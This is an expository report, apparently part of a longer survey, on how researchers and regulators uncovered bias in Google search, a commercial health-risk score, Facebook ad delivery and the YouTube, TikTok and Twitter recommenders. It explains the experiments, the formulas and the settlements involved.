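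The comma test revealed special treatment for Google Health, but it could not show what happened across the whole shopping market. The Commission opened formal proceedings in November 2010 and eventually examined 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries, along with traffic data and internal documents. One of those documents, from 2006, included the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work," referring to Google's first shopping service.

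In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its later shopping service in search results. It found that Google had given the service a prominent place at or near the top of the results page and exempted it from algorithms that could demote rival comparison sites. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page, while the first page received about 95% of clicks. The Commission dated the conduct from January 2008 in Britain and Germany and found that it had spread to 13 countries by the end of 2013.

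A low rank alone wouldn't have shown that Google was favoring its own shopping service. Comparison sites often copy product descriptions from elsewhere, and a search engine can reasonably rank such pages below original ones. The Commission objected to Google demoting competitors while exempting itself, not to demotion as such. A competitor could see its own pages fall in the results but couldn't tell whether the same rule would have demoted Google's.

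The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, although it rejected the Commission's finding that the conduct had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. These rulings concerned how Google treated its own service compared with its rivals from 2008 onwards, and didn't decide whether anyone at Google had deliberately demoted Foundem in June 2006. The case only partly fits the category of designed bias, because the special placement was a design decision but the original demotion may have come from a general quality filter.

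The harm therefore began in either June 2006, for Foundem, or January 2008, for the conduct that the Commission condemned. Google's staff must have known about the special placement when they built it. Foundem noticed its own demotion within days, and Edelman published evidence of favouritism in 2010. Comprehensive evidence on shopping searches became available only with the Commission's decision in 2017, and Google changed its shopping display that September. For most of the 11 years between Foundem's demotion and the decision, the victims had noticed the harm but lacked a way to prove its cause.

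### The health-risk score: cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as additional nurses and easier access to appointments. These programmes are expensive, so many organisations use a risk score to choose patients. Such tools assess about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at a large teaching hospital. The score used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. At this hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

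The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic qualification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes, among other problems.

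The explanation was that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to care, such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. If a white patient and a Black patient have the same five conditions but expected costs of $12,000 and $10,200, a programme that admits patients above $11,000 will take only the white patient. The hospital then offers the Black patient less help because the system correctly predicted that this patient would receive less care.

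The score was designed to predict cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. A check of its predictions against actual costs would therefore have found almost no racial bias. The harm came from optimizing for cost, so predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have fixed the problem and could have made it worse.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

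They also tested a more practical fix, changing what the system predicted. They trained three new models on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted variable nearly doubled the Black share without giving the model any information about race. The share was still far below 46.5%, but that figure comes from sorting patients by illnesses the researchers could already see, while these models had to predict them. The choice of variable is still a judgment. Counting conditions gives mild asthma and heart failure equal weight, for example, and a programme intended to save money might reasonably be designed around avoidable costs.

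The company that made the score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tested a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Most of the bias could therefore be removed using data the company already had. The test was a simulation, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

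When the study appeared in October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the score. They told the company to stop using the score unless it could show that the score didn't discriminate. Optum answered, correctly, that the model was highly predictive of cost, as designed, but the problem was that it had been designed to predict cost.

The harm began no later than 2013, the first year in the data, and probably earlier, so at least about six years passed before it became public. The study identifies no insider who noticed the bias before the researchers did, and the company changed the predicted variable in its tests only after the researchers contacted it. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what would be expected if presumed neutrality delayed detection, because the hospital had the necessary data and the comparison was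 simple. But the bias could have gone unnoticed even if nobody believed the score was impartial, since a customer who cared mainly about costs could have checked the predictions carefully every year and been satisfied.

Obermeyer and colleagues also needed access to records that linked each patient's score, race and later health, which the hospital gave them. As with the apprenticeship website, the computer program alone would not have revealed the disparity. With only a list of the patients admitted to the programme, they would have lacked a denominator, like anyone counting names at St George's. The records that allow the strongest comparisons usually belong to the institution with the most to lose from them, so outsiders have often had to find tests they could run without its permission.

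## Experiments that buy ads: how neutral targeting led to skewed delivery

Researchers can test an ad platform by buying ads on it. An advertiser chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform chooses which of those people do see it (delivery). The platform then tells the advertiser, or a researcher who buys an ad, how many men and women it reached. By 2019 researchers had used these reports to show that Facebook could deliver job ads to very different audiences even when the advertiser had asked for everybody. They call such a difference skew, whether or not it is unlawful.

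### How an auction can shut out a group

Each time a user comes to a space for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

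The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, so Meta's models determine the bid as well as the estimated action rate and quality score.

Suppose a job ad has a quality score of zero and a bid of 10. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click on it, and the best rival ad is worth 0.25 for every user.

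Men: 10 × 0.03 = 0.30, which beats 0.25

Women: 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, which loses to 0.25

Only men see the ad, although they are just one and a half times as likely as women to click. In an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 50 people would have clicked if shown the ad, but 20 of them are women and never see it. In practice, the values of rival ads vary from one auction to the next, so the ad would win some auctions for women and the split would be less extreme.

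Skew can also arise when men and women are equally interested. Suppose the predicted rate is 3% for both, but other advertisers bid more for women, so the best rival ad is worth 0.35 for a woman and 0.25 for a man. The job ad is worth 0.30 for everyone, so it again reaches only men. Raising the bid to 12 makes it worth 0.36, enough to reach both. An advertiser with little money can therefore end up with a male audience because men are cheaper to reach.

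Both examples produce the same report of an all-male audience. To tell whether the platform's predictions or the market caused it, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other constant.

### The early evidence, and who was to blame

The first demonstration concerned Google's ad system. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) credits the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney with showing in 2013 that the system was more likely to deliver ads for arrest records alongside Black names than white ones. Her finding didn't settle who was responsible. The advertiser might have written different ads for different names, or Google's software might have learned the pattern from users' clicks.

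A later study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2024), summarised by Liu (2026) in *Fairness Drift*, suggests another possibility. They also found that the search ads they studied appeared more often after searches for Black names. They attributed this to the algorithm learning more slowly where it had less data, and the disparity faded as data accumulated.

In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran a more controlled test of Google with simulated accounts. Their software opened many browsers that differed only in the gender declared in Google's ad settings. The "male" browsers received far more ads than the "female" ones for a coaching service that promised highly paid executive jobs. Because the researchers had assigned the genders at random, they could be confident that gender caused the difference. But they couldn't see whether the advertiser had asked for men or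 Google had picked them.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica tested what advertisers could do by buying housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook ran the ads, and responded to the test by banning some of these exclusions for housing ads. The test was quick and its result easy to understand, because the discriminatory choice was an option on a form. It did not show how Facebook delivered ads that excluded nobody.

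In a study published in 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker bought a Facebook ad promoting careers in science and technology and targeted men and women alike. Facebook showed it to more men, even though the site had more female users and women were more likely to click. They attributed the skew to the ad market, where women cost more to reach because other advertisers want them.

### Taking Facebook's delivery apart

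In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the ad market from those of the platform's predictions. They spent a little over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which users saw millions of times.

The researchers first ran one ad at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, keeping the content and target audience the same. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The pattern held whether they targeted all American users or random lists of phone numbers. This supported Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, and it meant every later comparison had to use equal budgets.

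The researchers then varied the content, running paired ads at the same time, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. To find out which part of the ad mattered, they stripped both down to a blank picture and a web link. The audience was then 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored almost all of the skew.

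The skew was there from the start of each run, before the software had any clicks to learn from. This was evidence against the explanation that the software had learned from men clicking more on the bodybuilding ad. When the researchers swapped the pictures of two ads about six and a half hours into a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates showed no significant change.

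Ali and colleagues therefore suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. They took ten pictures, five of stereotypical interest to men and five to women, and made each one 98% transparent. A person saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. If delivery depended only on how people reacted, all the white squares should have reached similar audiences.

When the ads targeted all American users, the near-invisible "male" pictures reached an audience about 58% male, and the near-invisible "female" pictures reached one about 44% male. When the ads targeted smaller lists of phone numbers, the gap was narrower, about 43% against 39%. In both cases, the researchers found no significant difference in delivery between the near-invisible pictures and the ordinary versions. They don't know exactly how the classifier works, but users can't have caused the skew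 by reacting to differences between pictures they couldn't see.

#### Jobs and houses

Race was harder to measure, because Facebook reports an audience's gender and location but not its race. Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They built an audience of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported showing the ad to someone in Raleigh, that person was probably white. The researchers also built a second audience with the regions reversed, to check that they weren't mistaking a difference between cities for one between races. They excluded the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen areas.

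They then advertised eleven kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, with links to real listings. Each job had five versions with different pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and no person at all. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same bidding strategy and the same target audience. The most extreme results were these:

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
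| Lumber industry | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Competition from other advertisers can't explain why these ads reached different audiences. The same users were eligible to see the lumber ad and the taxi ad, which ran on the same day against the same competitors. If the platform had ignored the ads' content, any skew in their audiences would have been the same. The remaining cause is the platform's prediction of who would find each ad relevant.

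The housing ads' audiences varied little by gender but considerably by race, from about 51% to more than 72% Black. The higher figure was close to that of a generic ad unrelated to housing, so comparing ads is more informative than looking at either figure alone. Ali and colleagues claim skew only where two ads running at the same time reached different audiences, and they don't claim that their results apply to all lumber ads.

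### Comparable jobs and comparable colleges

A company could still object that a lumberjack and a cashier need different qualifications. If more men in the audience are qualified to fell trees, delivering the ad to men might be defensible, and American employment law takes qualifications into account.

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed a test for this objection in 2021. They paired ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where more of them are women. Someone who can deliver a pizza can generally deliver groceries, so a difference between the two audiences can't be due to qualifications. Facebook delivered the Domino's ad to a more male audience than the Instacart ad. The researchers found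 no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that selling job ads by auction doesn't inevitably cause it.

Their 2024 study applied the same design to education, pairing ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public universities. Some for-profit colleges have a record of leaving students with debt and poor job prospects. Corpus and Koenecke describe the finding as ads for "predatory colleges" going more to Black users than to white users. Unlike in the job experiments, the group shown more of the ads is the one that may be harmed.

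### Do the audiences simply reflect what people want?

The main defence of skewed delivery is that it reflects users' interests. Advertisers pay to reach people who will respond, and users would rather see ads they care about. Corpus and Koenecke cite a result showing that if two groups really respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers performance even when the platform's predictions are perfectly accurate. Ali and colleagues accept a similar argument for music. Their ad for the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and their ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white, which might mean the system was working as intended.

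The defence fits some of the evidence badly. Lambrecht and Tucker's ad reached fewer women although women clicked more. In the image experiments, people saw only white squares, but the software distributed them according to what it detected in the files. It was therefore using a prediction of how men and women would respond, rather than their response to what they saw. The prediction may often be right, but when it is wrong, the platform collects little evidence of the error.

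Imana and colleagues compared ads for jobs that require the same qualifications, so differences in ability can't excuse the skewed delivery. But two people with the same qualifications can want different jobs. Women may click more on an Instacart ad than on a Domino's one, perhaps because they know women who work at Instacart. The experiment therefore leaves open whether Facebook predicted interest accurately.

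Even an accurate prediction doesn't justify skewed delivery of job or housing ads. In the worked example, the 20 women who would have clicked are just as interested as the 30 men who do, but they miss the ad because of what the platform predicts about other women. They also can't know they missed it. Ali and colleagues point out that someone who wants to see the ads in a magazine for another audience can pick it up, but a Facebook user can't look up the job ads that the software didn't show them.

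Platforms could respect people's interests better by asking about them. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a paper for the research and advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends that platforms find out users' preferences about ads for economic opportunities instead of relying on the platforms' own judgments of relevance. A woman who said she was looking for outdoor work would then see the lumber ad regardless of what other women clicked on.

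### Why delivery went untested for so long

After ProPublica's investigation, the argument about discrimination on Facebook was mostly about advertisers. That suited the company's legal position. In one case, it claimed immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content, and argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." In a March 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, it agreed to remove age, gender and postcode from the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads.

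These limits on targeting did not address delivery, and may have increased its influence. An advertiser who can't narrow the audience submits a broader one, which gives the platform more people to choose from.

On 28 March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination. HUD's original complaint, from August 2018, had covered ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their results on 3 April.

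Facebook's reply was close to the truth as far as public evidence went, but the company was best placed to check. Almost anyone who bought ads could also have checked for gender skew, because Facebook's reports already broke down each audience by gender and a pair of ads cost a few tens of dollars. This is roughly what we would expect if presumed neutrality caused the delay.

For race, lack of access is the better explanation. Facebook gave advertisers no racial breakdown, and the method based on voter records works only where such records exist. Not everyone had assumed that delivery was neutral, since several researchers had already suggested that it might discriminate. Ali and colleagues attribute the lack of knowledge at least partly to how hard it is to separate the causes without the platform's help. A single advertiser who noticed a mostly male audience could not have told whether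 the picture, the budget or the time of day caused it.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The government and Meta settled in June 2022. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed according to the department. Meta also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. This tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had modified it under the 2019 settlement, but an outside audit found that the demographic bias persisted.

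The main obligation was to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with those who did. The comparison uses two ratios for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular ad.

The variance adds up the gaps between the two and halves the total:

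Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and the ad's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's showings from women to men. The benchmark depends on use of the platform rather than headcount. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw 60% of recent ads, a fully compliant housing ad would have 60% of its showings go to women.

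Meta's system measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs, and multiplies the bid up or down to reduce the variance. In the worked example, raising the bid for women from 10 to 13 would make the ad worth 0.26 to them, enough to beat the rival's 0.25. The software works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement for the ad, and doesn't receive any individual's race or gender. For the measurement, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

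The system went into operation in January 2023, nearly four years after Ali and colleagues published. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets. Each specifies the minimum share of housing ads, known as coverage, that must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets for ads shown more than 1,000 times and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

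| Variance measured | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target. But the final targets still allowed almost a fifth of these ads to have a racial variance above 10%.

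#### What the reviewer could check

The independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its figures matched Meta's exactly.

That agreement shows that Meta's calculations were correct, but not that its data were. Guidehouse had no records of individual deliveries, so it tested Meta's methods on its own artificial data. The results were sensitive to how confident the software must be before it assigns someone to a racial group, though Guidehouse judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. As Imana and colleagues point out, the reviewer ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It could confirm that Meta had met the agreed targets, but not that meeting them led more people to see housing ads.

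### What the remedy cost, and who paid

Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. The formula counts showings rather than people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the showings are evenly split, so the variance from a 50:50 benchmark is zero. The targets also give every qualifying ad equal weight, however often it is shown. Among 32,867 political ads on Meta's platforms, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. A company could therefore meet an 81% target while leaving out the ads that make up most showings. The researchers don't claim that Meta used this loophole.

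To test the system, the researchers ran identical ads with and without it. Labelling an ad as a housing ad switches the system on, but running a real housing ad without the label would break Meta's rules. So they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, with a budget of $20 per ad.

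The system reduced racial variance, which exceeded 10% in all 18 race comparisons without it and in none with it. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons. The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures, because outsiders can't see the eligible ratio. The researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the benchmark. Still, ads that had reached very different racial audiences reached similar ones once the system was on.

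But on average the system also cut the number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. For the hair product ad, whose audience was mostly Black and female without the system, both groups being compared lost exposure in four of six tests. This is levelling down, or making groups equal by taking from one without giving to the other. It could have happened in the worked example if the system had lowered the bid for men from 10 to 8. The ad's value in the auction for men would have fallen to 0.24 and it would have lost there too, so the disparity would have disappeared only because nobody saw the ad.

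The loss can be avoided. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same money. Meta could divide budgets this way for American housing advertisers, who can't do it themselves because the rules against discriminatory targeting forbid them to choose an audience by race or gender, even to correct the platform's skew.

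Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar approach on Google, which has no equivalent of Meta's system. A state agency was advertising a website for people starting businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024 its search ads skewed consistently towards users Google labelled male. Early in 2025 the researchers split the budget between men, women and users whose gender Google couldn't infer, and the skew fell. This cost more than ignoring gender, but less than more detailed demographic targeting.

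#### Job and credit ads

Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system voluntarily to American job and credit ads, and it later did so. No court set targets for these ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% with no label. They ran only one ad on three audiences, so the result can't show how the system treats job ads generally. But it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker than the one with legal targets, and the voluntary version covered job ads, where Ali and colleagues had found the most extreme skew.

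### After June 2026, and in Europe

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with Meta's duties under the settlement to run the system, meet the targets and submit to a reviewer. Liu, writing in November 2026, also gives June as the end of the oversight and mentions no extension. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since, or at what strength. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations had the same term, so the government became free to bring a case about later conduct.

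The results from the years of oversight are little evidence of how ads were delivered afterwards, even if Meta changed nothing, because part of the skew comes from other advertisers' bids, which change constantly. Liu measured a comparable effect in Cook County, Illinois, where property tax assessments had overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, this bias shrank by nearly a fifth while the official values stayed frozen, because the prices of cheaper homes were rising faster. Similarly, if shops paid more to reach women, a job ad could shift back towards men with no change to Meta's code.

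In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness bought job ads on Facebook in several countries, including the Netherlands and France, without targeting either gender. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mainly to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women, much as it had with American job ads. The group and its partners took the results to national equality bodies.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, found indirect sex discrimination, which means that an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. Under that definition, neither Meta's intentions nor the advertiser's neutral targeting matters. Meta rejected the French finding. Neither body can compel the company to change its software, and the American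 targets applied only to housing ads shown in the United States. European regulators therefore have no agreed measure of how much skew Meta must remove from job ads.

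## Audits of recommendations and feeds: simulated accounts, volunteers and randomised trials

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but platforms don't routinely tell outsiders which videos or posts they recommended to whom. Researchers who want to know whether a recommender promotes harmful content have to record its recommendations themselves or run an experiment on its users. Either way, they have to account for people who seek such content out. Someone watching a conspiracy video may have followed a recommendation or subscribed to the channel years ago.

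YouTube has been the main subject of this dispute. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that its recommender might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics feared that it led people down a "rabbit hole" by offering slightly more extreme videos each time, because these held their attention. In 2019 YouTube changed the recommender to promote fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, and later reported that viewing of such videos from recommendations had fallen by 50%. The most careful audits all came after that change.

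### Simulated accounts on YouTube and TikTok

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated accounts. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

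To place a video politically, the researchers looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those people followed:

Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones scores +0.8. The recommendations showed little sign of a rabbit hole over the 20 steps. The average slant of the very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and on the very left it moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

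But the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. Even a low rate per recommendation can affect many accounts. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. However, the list includes socialist and "intellectual dark web" channels as well as QAnon and white-identity ones, so 36.1% is not the share of accounts that were recommended extremist channels.

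The accounts also received more right-wing than left-wing material. Even for centrist accounts, the first video on the homepage was right or very right 44% of the time and centrist only 30%. An audit described in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) seems to point the other way, since YouTube moved accounts away from extreme-right videos faster than from extreme-left ones. The two results can both be true, because a recommender can offer more of one side's videos and still move viewers away from that side's extremes faster.

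The more serious limitation is that these simulated accounts accepted every recommendation. They show what would happen to a person who did the same, but Haroon and colleagues had no data on what real people click.

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, took simulated accounts a step further on TikTok. Their software learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking, watching or skipping, steer the feed towards a chosen topic and mood. Other models score each video from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the topic and for how negative it is, and the software earns a reward for getting close to the target:

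Reward = 1 − (distance from target ÷ √2)

If the target is negative content about eating disorders, a video that scores 0.9 for topic and 0.8 for negativity gets an overall score of 0.84. A cheerful cat video that scores 0 for topic and 0.1 for negativity gets 0.05. In one of eight experiments, the researchers got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run.

Simulated accounts programmed to seek harmful videos are a good way to find out how easily someone can fill a feed with them. A regulator could also use such accounts to check whether skipping the videos is enough to remove them from the feed. Because the accounts seek these videos, they can't show whether the feed recommends them to people who aren't looking for them.

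Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) pooled 151 audits of YouTube, Google Search, TikTok and other services. They estimated that 8–10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, while about a quarter actively protected users. The 8–10% estimate is several times the rate that Haroon and colleagues found. Auditors choose their own starting points and definitions of harm, so the pooled figure does not measure what an average user sees.

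### Volunteers: what people actually watch

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied real viewers in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed alongside them. The researchers sorted political channels into mainstream, "alternative" (roughly, anti-"woke" commentary) and extremist.

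Only 15.4% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6.1% watched one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who had expressed hostile attitudes to women in a survey two years earlier watched far more of this material than others. About half the views came from links outside YouTube.

Chen and colleagues also gave the rabbit hole a definition strict enough to count. The table adds one condition at a time.

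| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| …and it was a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| …and the viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| …or to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a small share, but 3% of American adults would be nearly eight million people in less than half a year. For extremist channels alone, the figure was 1.0% of participants. The researchers call their estimates a lower bound, partly because the extension didn't cover phones.

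The finding that viewers already held hostile views doesn't rule out the recommender's influence either. Some of them may have acquired their subscriptions, and perhaps their resentment, through recommendations before 2019. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues covered part of that earlier period in a study published in 2021, which used browsing records from 2016 to 2019. They found no general drift towards radical videos over time or within long sessions. But the records showed only what people opened, so the researchers couldn't tell what YouTube had offered them.

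### Counterfactual bots

Simulated accounts show what the recommender offers an invented user, and browsing records show what a real user chooses. Neither shows what the same real user would have watched without making any choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

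1. The researchers take a run of 120 videos that a real person watched, from a panel of 87,988 Americans.
2. Four simulated accounts, or bots, watch the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube has the same evidence about each bot.
3. One of them, the control bot, watches the person's remaining 60 videos.
4. The other three abandon the person's history. One always plays the top sidebar recommendation, another picks at random from the sidebar, and another picks at random from the homepage.
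5. The researchers compare how partisan the last 60 videos were for each bot.

They define the user's preference as the difference:

Preference = control bot's partisanship − recommendation-following bot's partisanship

Suppose 0 is the political centre and positive scores are right-wing. The control bot, which repeats a real person's viewing, averages 0.20, and the bot that follows recommendations averages 0.12. Researchers running an ordinary audit with simulated accounts would see only the 0.12 and conclude that YouTube feeds right-wing videos to right-wing users. Researchers studying browsing records would see only the 0.20 and could not explain it. With both numbers, researchers can tell that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. If the numbers were reversed, the recommender would be making the person's viewing more extreme.

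The experiment used the histories of 125 people, including all the heaviest far-right viewers the researchers had found. For centrists, it made little difference whether a bot followed the person or the recommendations. For far-right viewers, following the recommendations led to more moderate videos, and the gap grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. Twenty such videos would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across all videos. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

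The researchers also tested whether far-right recommendations stop when a user changes what they watch. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is the strongest evidence against the rabbit hole, but what the formula measures as "preference" may partly reflect tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. The control bot replays the choices of a person who had been using YouTube, probably for years. In the ten-round example from the simulations, a user who has already seen item B eight times would click on it 80% of the time. If a counterfactual bot started from there, those clicks would be counted as the user's preference. The experiment therefore measures what the recommender adds over the next 60 videos,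 but not how it had already influenced the user. It also measures only partisanship, so it would miss a false video about vaccines or a harmful one about dieting. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing the earlier version would mean recreating it, which as far as they know is impossible.

### Twitter's holdout group

A platform can avoid much of this difficulty by withholding its ranking system from some users at random. Twitter did so when it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. It left 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this holdout group, which had nearly two million daily users, with a sample of 4% of the others. They measured how much further ranking carried a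 set of tweets:

Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of holdout users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of the holdout group and 6% of users with the ranked feed, their amplification is 100%.

The researchers used tweets by legislators from April to August 2020 to compare the largest mainstream parties of the left and right in seven countries. The party of the right had significantly higher amplification in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than moderate ones, contrary to what critics had expected.

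The researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians one by one. Results for individuals can differ from results for whole parties because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches ten people in the old feed, none of them shared. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 20. If one party's politicians still reach different people, the party's audience grows from 20 to 40, or by 100%. If the other party's politicians both gain the same ten people, its audience grows only to 30, or by 50%, a difference that a check for equal treatment of individuals would miss.

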